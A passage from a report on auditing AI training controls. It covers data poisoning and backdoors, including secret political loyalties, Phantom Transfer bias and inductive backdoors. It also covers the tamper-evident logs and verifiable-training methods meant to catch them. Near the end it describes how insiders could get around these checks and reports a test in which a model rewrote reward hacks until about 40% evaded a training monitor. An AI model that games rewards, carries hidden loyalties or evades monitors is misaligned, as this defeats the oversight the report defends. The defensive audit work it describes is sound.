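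Hashes also help against one kind of outside attack. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages itself. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put up something else. The NSA guidance says an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the list's publisher includes a hash of every page, the developer can discard any page that no longer matches its hash. This doesn't work for pages the developer finds with its own collection software, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

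A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the company computed the original hash. If the file already contained poisoned data at that point, the hash will still match.

Write-once storage adds a preventive control by blocking anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The auditor checks who can shorten that period and has an administrator try to overwrite a harmless test file. When a company has to delete data, for example after a privacy complaint, it should make a new version without the data and record who approved the deletion. A common gap is that the company locks the finished dataset but leaves the folder where staff assemble it open to editing, so an insider could alter the data shortly before it is locked.

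### Approving additions

A second person approving 20,000 new examples can't read every one, as a reviewer can with 20 lines of code. They can look at a summary of where the examples came from, why the team wants them, how they were processed and what the automated screens flagged, and then read a random sample.

An approver who reads only a selection of the examples can easily miss poisoned ones. Suppose 32 of the 20,000 examples are poisoned. That number was enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. An approver who reads 200 at random has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and would still have to recognise it. The system should choose the 200, because the author of the addition could leave out every poisoned example.

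The auditor asks for an approval that names the dataset's hash, a list of the examples the approver read, and any questions the approver raised. The auditor also looks for standing approvals. For example, a manager may have approved a contractor's first delivery, and a script may then have added a new delivery every night without review. The company's records would show an approved source, even though nobody had approved most of the data.

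### Suppliers and contractors

When a company buys data, the supplier runs some of the controls. ETSI requires developers to carry out due diligence on outside providers. The NSA suggests asking suppliers to certify formally that their data is free from known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known material, a supplier could truthfully sign it without ever checking its data for poison.

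The auditor can get better evidence by asking how the supplier works, including who wrote the examples, whether the supplier used subcontractors, who could edit the files before delivery, and whether the hash of the delivered file matches the one the developer received. The contract should give the developer and its auditor the right to inspect all of this. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that suppliers could keep auditable custody records, but they think more research is needed on how a supplier can prove its data is sound.

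Contractors may also use an AI model to write examples that the developer is paying them to write themselves. The source record would then describe the examples as human work, and the developer would not know which model had influenced them. The developer can reduce this risk by having contractors work on its own systems, where it can log how they produce each example.

### Automated screening

Automated screens are the only practical way to examine every document in a large dataset. They range from simple word counts to AI models that rate each document.

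Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a screen for poisoned documents would have to be. They assume that 250 documents, totaling about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor, and that the screen catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An outsider would then have to place about 250,000 documents in the collected data to get 250 past the screen. Those documents would make up only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token dataset. If the screen caught only 99%, 25,000 documents would be enough. An insider who can add documents after the screen needs only 250.

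The auditor asks which version of the screen ran, what threshold it used, what it flagged, and who decided what to do about each flag. Anyone who can release flagged examples without anyone else's approval can undo the screen. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting samples known to be bad to check that nobody has weakened the screen. The auditor should choose some of these samples, because the people who built the screen would tend to pick the kinds it catches.

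There is no agreed standard that these controls must meet to pass an audit. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor", but says developers should ideally describe their methods and publish test results.

### When screening the data beats questioning the model

An experiment from May 2026 suggests that screening is still worthwhile. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one unnamed politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

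The smallest, middle and largest models showed the behaviour in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models, using five techniques with prompts written in advance. For example, they asked directly, or wrote the start of an answer and let the model finish it. When the tester didn't know the politician's name, all five techniques had a detection rate of 0% on every model, even if the tester knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. When the tester knew the name, the techniques detected the loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts, and the average for each of the three models was between 3% and 6%.

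An automated auditing agent that held longer conversations did better only when it knew both the name and the conditions, and it then drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. The smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had tampered with it, so the agent's results for that model show very little.

For the screening test, Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of the 7-billion-weight model, mixing the poisoned conversations with a larger number of ordinary ones each time. They took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Haiku's instructions didn't mention politicians or loyalty.

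| Poisoned share of the data | How often the trained model showed the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 out of 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Even the result in the last row is much better than chance, because only about one in 32 conversations in that mixture is poisoned. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Questioning the same three models had revealed almost nothing, even when the tester knew the name. An auditor who can see the data may therefore find something that one who can only talk to the model will miss.

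The counts are tiny, though. Lamerton and Roger report how many flags were right but not how many poisoned conversations the screen missed. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations at the three shares of poisoned data, so the screen probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. The researchers also used small models and only fine-tuned them. The poisoned data was conspicuous, since it included conversations in which an assistant encourages political violence.

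Lamerton and Roger also used a lot of poisoned data. They diluted it with ordinary conversations, but kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned conversation at about 48,000. In the same kind of model, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase needed fewer than 900 examples to work every time. An insider with a modest aim would leave much less poisoned data for a screen to find.

Suppose the example developer has 500,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 are poisoned. A random sample of 100 would have only a 5% chance of including a poisoned one, so the developer should screen the whole dataset. In each of Lamerton and Roger's samples, the screen gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the screen would flag 10,000 harmless examples and perhaps 100 poisoned ones. At a minute each, one person could check them in about a month,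 which seems worth it for a dataset that shapes a released model. On a 100-trillion-token dataset, the same rate would produce more than a billion false alarms.

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than some other threats because it serves a specific person or organisation. It might help for a developer to list plausible beneficiaries, including its own executives, and search the data for material that favours them. This would work only if the favouritism is visible in the data.

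### Poison that screening misses

Sometimes tampering isn't visible in the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made fine-tuning datasets that looked like ordinary short answers. Models trained on them became biased in favour of a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom.

An AI screener caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject, even though the researchers had told it which subject to look for and exactly how they had made the data. Screens based on word counts caught at most 5.4%. The screens flagged clean data about as often, so their results were close to chance.

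Removing the flagged examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers about favourites after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, and in 64% after they removed the examples flagged by the fully informed screener. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the figure only to 60%. Rewriting worked better on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, where the figure fell from 78% to 24%.

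In the same study, an AI screener with no special information caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset, so the screeners weren't simply bad at the job.

Unlike subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer works between models with different base models. Draganov and colleagues found that data written by Google's Gemma 3 also affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A developer should therefore record which model wrote each example, even if another company built that model.

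Source records and approvals may work better here than screens. The strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. An insider might have to supply a large part of a dataset to get the same result, which is harder to hide than adding 250 documents. The study covered only fine-tuning on short answers and didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

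For the simplest version of this attack, questioning the model worked better than screening. A judge noticed something odd in every test of the models that always favoured Reagan, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Lamerton and Roger found that screening worked better than questioning, so a developer shouldn't drop one kind of test just because the other found nothing.

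Betley and colleagues described another difficult case, the inductive backdoor, in December 2025. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a model can learn both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither. Someone who checks each example for harmful content may therefore find none. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting such data.

That now looks a little too pessimistic. Draganov and colleagues tried fully informed screens on two datasets from Betley's research, and the AI screener caught every poisoned example in both. A word-count screen caught all the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other. So a screener can find this kind of poison when it is told what to look for, which wasn't true of Phantom Transfer. But nobody would tell the example developer's screener what an insider had planned, and these tests don't show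 how well an uninformed screener would do.

### What a clean opinion on data may say

If all these controls work, the auditor of the example developer might write:

> In our opinion, from 1 February to 30 November 2026, the company's controls gave reasonable assurance that the data recorded for Model A came from the recorded sources, that a second authorised person approved each addition and change, and that nobody could alter an approved version unnoticed. We give no opinion on whether the data contains errors or hidden material that could affect the model's behaviour.

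The last sentence is necessary because a poisoned dataset could pass through every control with accurate records and a valid signature. The auditor can still report screening results as facts, for example that the screen caught 46 of 50 planted samples. As with planted flaws in code, that figure applies only to poison similar to the planted samples.

The auditor also has to name the criteria used in the opinion. ETSI's standard includes criteria for source records, version control and suppliers. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their training and test data, but has not finished. An auditor could not use either one to conclude that a dataset is harmless.

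The word "recorded" also matters in the opinion, because the auditor needs separate evidence from the logs to show that Model A's training jobs read this data and no other. If the records have gaps, the auditor should say how much of the data the gaps affect. For example, if 8% of the fine-tuning examples came from a folder with no source records, the opinion can't cover those examples.

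## Checking the change logs and tying them to the finished model

Most of an auditor's tests on access, code review and data start from the developer's logs. If an engineer deletes the entry for a change, an auditor sampling from the log will never select that change. Even an unaltered log may omit some training runs, or describe a run that didn't produce the released model. The auditor needs a separate test for each of these problems.

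### Whether anyone altered the log

One common protection is a hash chain. The logging program hashes the first entry, joins that hash to the text of the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues in the same way:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint of the log up to entry i. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so anyone who edits, deletes or reorders an entry changes every later fingerprint. An auditor who has kept the last one can recompute the chain and check that it still ends there.

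To do that, the auditor needs the whole log. A Merkle tree lets the developer prove that one entry is in the log without handing over the rest. The program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. The example developer's 40,000 entries produce 40,000 hashes, then 20,000, then 10,000, and so on down to the root.

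Suppose the auditor wants to check entry 23,417, a change to a grader. The developer supplies the entry and the hash next to it in the tree. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the two hashes and hashes the result, then repeats this with each further hash the developer supplies. The final result should equal the root. A tree for 40,000 entries needs 16 levels, because 15 levels hold only 32,768 entries (2¹⁵) and 16 hold 65,536 (2¹⁶). The proof takes one hash per level, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of 40 million entries would need only 26 hashes.

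Checking the log against the root won't detect tampering if the developer keeps the only copy of the root. Any of the four administrators who run the example developer's log storage could delete an entry, rebuild the tree in seconds and replace the old root with the new one. The developer should therefore send each root to someone outside the company, such as the auditor or a regulator. This is safe because a root reveals nothing useful about the entries.

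An administrator can rewrite recent entries until the developer sends the next root, so sending roots every hour instead of every month cuts the time available from up to a month to an hour at most. The auditor compares the outsider's copies with roots recomputed from the log, and treats a missing or late root as a deficiency. Outsiders who receive roots should also compare them with each other, because a dishonest developer could keep two logs and show a different one to each.

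### Whether the log is complete

A Merkle tree can't reveal a training run that nobody logged, so the auditor looks for unlogged runs by comparing the log with records that other people keep, as an accountant compares a ledger with a bank statement.

Suppose the example developer rents 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for training. Over the 30 days of November, the cloud provider bills it for 14.4 million GPU-hours. Logged runs account for 13.1 million and idle time and repairs for 1.2 million, leaving 100,000 unaccounted for. The auditor looks up those machines and hours in the scheduler's records to find out who was using them. The explanation is often innocent, such as jobs that crashed before they wrote a log entry.

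A gap of 100,000 GPU-hours is under 1% of the bill, but it is enough to train a small model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights from scratch in about 32,000 GPU-hours, using unusually slow software. A fine-tuning run that plants a backdoor might need only 50 GPU-hours. This comparison can therefore catch a large hidden run but will probably miss a small one.

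The auditor should also check that each training run in the log appears in the scheduler's records. If the log describes a week of training on machines that the scheduler lists as idle, someone may have invented the run.

Bills and electricity readings are more independent than the scheduler's records because they usually come from another company. The developer's own administrators run the scheduler, and an insider who can edit the log might be able to edit the scheduler's records too. But power is a crude measure of computation. In the Open-1B run, the GPUs drew about half their maximum power on average while doing only about 5% of the calculations they could theoretically do. A power reading can show that a supposedly idle machine was busy, but not what it was computing.

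*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a stricter check. The data centre's hardware would log occasional snapshots of the weights it was processing, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each one. The developer could not hide a run by leaving it out of its records if a snapshot had captured it. But repeating every run to confirm the records would take as much computing as the original training, so the auditor would need a less computationally intensive way to detect false records.

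### Following the weights from one checkpoint to the next

An insider can also edit a weights file directly, which takes almost no computing time. Signed checkpoints help expose such edits. When a job saves a checkpoint, it signs the file's hash together with the run's name, the step number and the hash of the checkpoint it started from. The auditor begins with the released file and follows the signatures back to the random starting weights. If a job started from a file that no earlier job signed, someone may have changed the weights in between.

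The link between the change logs and the released model often breaks at the last step. Developers commonly quantise a model before release, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run. The rounded file has a different hash, so the signature on the original doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem. One remedy is to record the exact conversion steps, so that an auditor can repeat them on the signed weights and check that the result matches the released file.

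A valid signature shows that a program with access to the key saved the file, but not that the recorded code and data produced the weights. Someone who controlled the job could load altered weights halfway through and have the job sign them as usual. The most direct way to rule this out is to repeat some of the training.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

The auditor picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints, loads the first, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that to restart training, the first checkpoint has to include the running averages that the training software keeps, the current position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random number generator, as well as the weights.

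Even then, an honest re-run on a different kind of GPU usually gives slightly different weights. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should equal −65,503, but the format can't store that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 disappears. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split them differently. In another example from *Hawkeye*, the same short calculation gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.002 on its A100. Such differences build up over a long training run.

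The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a saboteur could hide a small change within that margin.

### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept approximate matches and look for other signs of a false record. They call this proof-of-training-data, although their method is a set of statistical tests and falls short of a proof. The developer hands over its data, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor calculates

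M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where d is a training example, W is a checkpoint, and loss is the model's prediction error. If M is high, the model predicts d better than text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that models remember most strongly what they have just trained on, so M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model saw d. If the developer invented a checkpoint, there is no such peak. If it skipped some of the data it claims to have used, the peak is weaker.

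This test can't find extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to try. Re-running a stretch of training did reveal additions, in one case when the extra data equalled only 5% of the data declared for that stretch. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method can't spot inserted backdoors. The method is better suited to catching a developer that lies about most of its data than an insider who secretly adds 250 documents.

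Their rule for random numbers may be more useful against an insider. The developer must derive its random seed from hashes of all the training examples plus a 32-bit number it chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires a trainer who can draw "random" numbers that contain a secret pattern. Under this rule, the trainer can choose among only about four billion seeds, which is almost certainly far too few to find such a pattern by luck.

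### Repeating training exactly

If re-running a stretch of training should reproduce the original result to the last digit, the auditor doesn't need to allow a margin of error, and even one undeclared document in that stretch should cause a mismatch.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieves this with controlled rounding. The developer calculates at a higher precision than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences between GPUs' results. Occasionally a value falls so close to the halfway point that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The developer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

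The auditor repeats the whole training run, then the auditor and the developer each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of GPU, but they left training across many machines to future work.

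For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip, so anyone can repeat any of the run's roughly 81,000 steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash. Repeating them all would be too much work for one auditor, so volunteers are meant to share it. But training takes about five times as long as with standard software, a delay few commercial developers would accept.

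Xia and colleagues reduce the cost by having the auditor use the same kind of GPU and software as the developer. The auditor chooses which steps to repeat only after the developer has hashed a record of every step and sealed the log, so the developer can't know in advance which records the auditor will check.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted two false records and one skipped update. The auditing program chose ten steps at random. It accepted seven and then reached step 35, where the weights were recorded as unchanged. Its own calculation showed that the weights had changed, so it rejected the run. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

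Random checks work much better against widespread tampering than against a single altered step. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of picking an altered one is 5% if the saboteur altered one step and 41% if they altered ten. In a run the size of Open-1B's, an auditor who repeated 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of catching 250 undeclared documents spread over 250 steps. The chance would fall to 1% if the saboteur put all the documents in one step, though the backdoor might not take hold that way.

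Xia and colleagues tried to improve the chance of picking an altered step by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. For the same chance, this cut the auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, which didn't stand out in the records.

It may eventually be possible to repeat training exactly without slowing the developer down. Badash and colleagues can reproduce the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, knowing only which GPU did the original work. They have done this for individual multiplications, the main operation in training, but not yet for a whole training run.

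None of these experiments included reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to it, because the data doesn't exist until the model has made its attempts. This is a serious gap, given how much graders shape a model.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware could cover reinforcement learning too, because no one has to repeat the training to identify the program that ran. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When a protected job starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash. It also encrypts the memory so that the machine's operator can't read or change its contents. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved program. That program would also have to hash the data it reads, because the signature covers only the software.

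This has become much more practical for training. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 left the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, and that the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a modest slowdown when training on eight of the newer chips in a single machine, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they assumed it was secure. A large training run constantly moves data between thousands of machines, so the slowdown there might be different.

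The greatest weakness is physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker extracts secrets by putting a small device between a memory module and its slot. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. But *πCreds* (2026) points out that an attacker who extracts the signing key can sign false statements about what ran, which makes the guarantee worthless.

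*TEE Anchor* regards well-guarded data centres as safer, which is true for attacks by outsiders but not for attacks by technicians, who are allowed into the building. A developer that rents its machines faces less of this insider risk than one that owns them, because its own engineers can't open the cases.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its data or weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware or repeat the training. But the proofs take a very long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a network with about 10 million weights.

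*VeriLoRA* (2025) handled much larger models by covering only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a model with 13 billion weights, one step on one example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds to commit cryptographically to the values involved. At that rate, proving one pass through 10,000 examples would take one GPU about three months. Checking each proof takes less than four seconds.

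Liang and colleagues' method needs much less computation. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The researchers estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the main operations. The proof doesn't cover training, so a model with a dormant backdoor would pass.

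| Method | Largest language model tried | Measured cost | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | As little as 1.3% of the training computation, before any re-runs | The developer handed over its real checkpoints and followed the rule for random seeds |
| Controlled rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million, fine-tuning | 20–40% more time for the developer and 30–70% for the auditor, who repeats the whole run | At least one auditor is honest |
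| Same arithmetic on every chip (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion, full pre-training | About five times slower | Someone repeats the steps that matter |
| Sealed records and matching hardware (Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion audited and 14 billion repeated exactly, fine-tuning | 13–50% more training time at 7 billion, plus the re-runs | The random sample includes an altered step |
| Attested hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% slower | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted a key |
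| Zero-knowledge proofs (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion, fine-tuning | About 5 to 13 minutes per example | Standard cryptography holds |

For now, the example developer could reasonably send its log roots to an outsider, compare its computing bills with its logs, sign its checkpoints, and let the auditor repeat a few short stretches of training on matching machines. Attested hardware looks like the most promising addition for large runs because it slows training so little. But all these experiments were much smaller than a frontier training run, so an auditor still couldn't reach the highest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which requires ruling out serious deception by the developer.

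### When the log is accurate and the change is harmful

Suppose an engineer lowers the coefficient that penalises Model A for concealing its mistakes from 0.5 to 0.05, and a colleague approves the change without working out its effect. The log records the change and both names. Its root matches the regulator's copy, all computing time is accounted for, and a re-run reproduces the weights exactly. These checks confirm that the engineer made an approved change, but they can't establish whether the change was innocent.

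Likewise, if an insider gets poisoned examples into an approved dataset, a re-run will use the same examples and produce the same backdoor. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has properly recorded. Donaghy and colleagues say that exact re-runs establish which data a model learned from but don't remove its biases.

A reliable log becomes more valuable once someone suspects a problem. If users report that Model A hides its mistakes, investigators can search the log for every change to its graders, train small models with and without the suspicious changes to find the one responsible, and look up who wrote and approved it. They can also find every other model trained with the same grader.

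## Testing a sample and grading what fails

The auditor now knows who can change Model A, how the company reviews changes and how far to trust the logs. The auditor still has to find out whether staff followed the rules across 40,000 changes, and decide how serious each failure is.

### Following one change from start to finish

Auditors usually start with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction through the company using the same documents and software as the staff. At the example developer, the auditor might pick a change an engineer made to a grader in May. The auditor would find the request, read the edit and its approval, identify the package built from the code, and look up the first job that ran it and the checkpoint that job saved.

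At each step, the auditor questions the person who does the work. The PCAOB recommends questions that go beyond the chosen transaction, because they reveal the other kinds of transaction that pass through the same process. "What do you do when the approver is on holiday?" is a better question than "Do you get approval?" If the engineer replies that the team reuses last week's approved package and types in the new coefficient when starting the job, the auditor has learned of a way around the approval rule that might never have shown up in the approval records.

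Code, settings, datasets, graders and checkpoints usually take different routes to the model, so each needs its own walkthrough.

A walkthrough is usually enough to judge a control's design. If the control would fail even when everyone followed it exactly, the auditor can record the failure without testing whether staff followed it. The PCAOB requires less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does.

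### Testing whether staff follow the procedure

If a control is well designed, the auditor tests whether it works in practice by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records and repeating the control. When asked how they review a change, approvers tend to describe the official procedure. They also review more carefully when an auditor is watching. An approval record shows that someone approved the change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. To repeat the control, an engineer on the audit team reviews a past change without knowing what the original approver decided, then compares the two conclusions. This is slow, so it makes sense to save it for graders and other files with a large effect on the model.

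*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, tells the auditor to interview the people who lead development, read the policies, get a full list of models and compare it with the training logs, and then inspect the records for "a representative sample" of models. It doesn't give a sample size. Because the sample is drawn from models, and a developer may have only a dozen, an auditor could examine every model and still look at very few of the changes that went into them.

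The auditor should define a failure in writing before drawing the sample. For the example developer, a change might fail if no authorised second person approved its final version before a training job first used it. Otherwise, the engineers could argue afterwards that a chat message saying "looks fine" was an approval.

Auditors also need a rule for missing records, because staff could otherwise improve their results by discarding the worst ones. Under the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal agencies (GAO, 2026), the auditor counts a sampled item as a failure if the agency can't find the paperwork and the auditor has no other way to test the item. The auditor also considers whether the reason the paperwork is missing suggests fraud.

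### How many changes to check

Auditors use small samples. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory*, the usual guidance is to test a monthly control twice, a weekly control eight times and a control that operates daily or more often 30 times. Wolters Kluwer sells audit software and thinks samples miss too much, but these numbers are typical.

GAO's samples are a little larger. For a control that operates more than once a week, the auditor can check 45 items and accept no failures, 78 and accept one, 105 and accept two, 132 and accept three, or 158 and accept four. Each option gives 90% confidence that staff break the rule no more than 5% of the time.

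The arithmetic is simple when there are no failures. Suppose a fraction p of all changes lacks approval. The chance that n randomly chosen changes all turn out to have approval is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the failure rate, at confidence C, is the value of p that brings this chance down to 1 − C:

upper limit = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

If an auditor samples 60 changes and finds that all were approved, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unapproved changes is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true share were higher, a random sample of 60 would contain no unapproved changes less than 5% of the time. A clean sample of 60 is therefore compatible with about 1,950 unapproved changes out of 40,000.

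| Changes checked, all with approval | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Unapproved changes there could still be among 40,000 | Chance that the sample includes one particular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,800 | 0.08% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 2,580 | 0.11% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,950 | 0.15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 7.5% |

If one of the 60 changes had no approval, the upper limit would rise to about 7.7%, or more than 3,000 changes. An auditor who then kept drawing more changes until the result was acceptable would eventually pass almost any developer. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before extending a failed sample, and not to judge the extended sample by the same table.

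Accountants can accept a 5% limit, and GAO generally accepts 90% confidence, because they have other evidence, including direct tests of the figures in the accounts. If the controls are weak, the auditor does more of those tests. An auditor of training controls has much less other evidence, since testing the finished model may not reveal a backdoor. A single unapproved change to a grader could also affect everything the model does, whereas an unapproved invoice can misstate the accounts only by its own amount. The standard sample sizes therefore look too small for AI training.

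### Why a sample measures habits

A sample of 60 is good at finding common failures. If staff skip approval for 10% of changes, the sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. If a large team switches off the approval rule for three weeks and makes 600 changes in that time, the sample has about a 60% chance of including one. If a smaller team makes only 120 changes, the chance drops to about 16%.

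Random sampling measures how often people follow the procedure, but it is nearly useless for finding one malicious change. A sample of 60 changes from 40,000 has a 0.15% chance of including that change, and the auditor would have to check 38,000 changes for a 95% chance. Even if the sample included it, the auditor would probably pass it, because a careful insider would have persuaded a colleague to approve it and may have followed the rest of the procedure too.

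Wolters Kluwer describes a milder version of this problem. Auditors repeatedly find exceptions at large, well-known companies whose controls look strong. A control might fail only for one kind of item or on one occasion. At the example developer, the team that writes tasks for reinforcement learning might be the only one that breaks the rule, or everyone might follow it except in the week before a launch.

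The auditor can do better by sampling some groups separately. Suppose 900 of the 40,000 changes affect graders. A sample of 60 from that group has a 6.7% chance of including any given grader change, about 44 times the chance for a sample of the same size from all the changes. The auditor should also vary the tests from year to year, as the PCAOB requires, so that staff can't predict which months or teams will get the most attention.

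### Checking every change

Auditors have little reason to sample approval records, because the records are already on a computer and a short program can check all 40,000 in minutes. For each change, the program can check whether someone other than the author approved it, whether the approval covers the final version, whether the approver had the authority on that date, and whether the approval came before the first job that used the change.

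The result is an exact count. Suppose the program finds 212 changes that fail at least one check. Of these, 170 are emergency repairs that someone reviewed the next day, and 35 come from an automated tool that the company had permitted to skip review. The auditor can then spend days on the remaining seven. A sample of 60 would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of those seven.

The auditor should write the program that checks changes for approvals, or at least read it and run it on a separate copy of the records, because whoever writes it can hide a failure by leaving out one repository. The program also depends on a complete log, and it can't detect whether an approver understood the change or whether someone else was using the approver's account. It makes sense to run the program on every change and have people examine a sample to judge the quality of the reviews.

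### Planting harmless test changes

Planting flaws in code measures how often reviewers notice them, and the auditor can test other controls the same way. In a run the company will discard, someone could start a job from unapproved code, swap a checkpoint for a copy with a different hash, or add a spare account to the list of approvers. The auditor records which attempts the software blocks, which set off an alarm, and how long people take to respond.

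The formula for a clean sample works here too. If the company catches all 60 planted changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 4.9% of changes like them. The same percentage now limits how often a bad change would get through, which matters more for catching an insider than how often staff forget an approval.

The words "like them" are a serious limitation, as a test in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model high grades without doing the task properly. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem. It didn't reliably catch the others, including one where the model gives a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

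Anthropic then had its model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. With a single attempt at each, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

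Anthropic considers the harder test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. But an employee who could run the monitor privately could practice evading it in much the same way. The auditor should therefore have someone design planted changes to get past the controls, and report the results separately from those for easier changes.

An insider caught making a real malicious change could claim it was a planted test. The auditor should write a sealed list of every planted change in advance and confirm afterwards that the company has removed them all.

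### Grading the failures

Accountants sort failures into three grades. A deficiency exists when a control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect an error in time during their normal work. The most serious grade is a material weakness, which the developer and the auditor defined before testing. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough that the people who oversee the company's reporting should know about it. The grade depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do, though the auditor doesn't have to quantify the likelihood.

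A developer could use the PCAOB's reporting rules almost unchanged:

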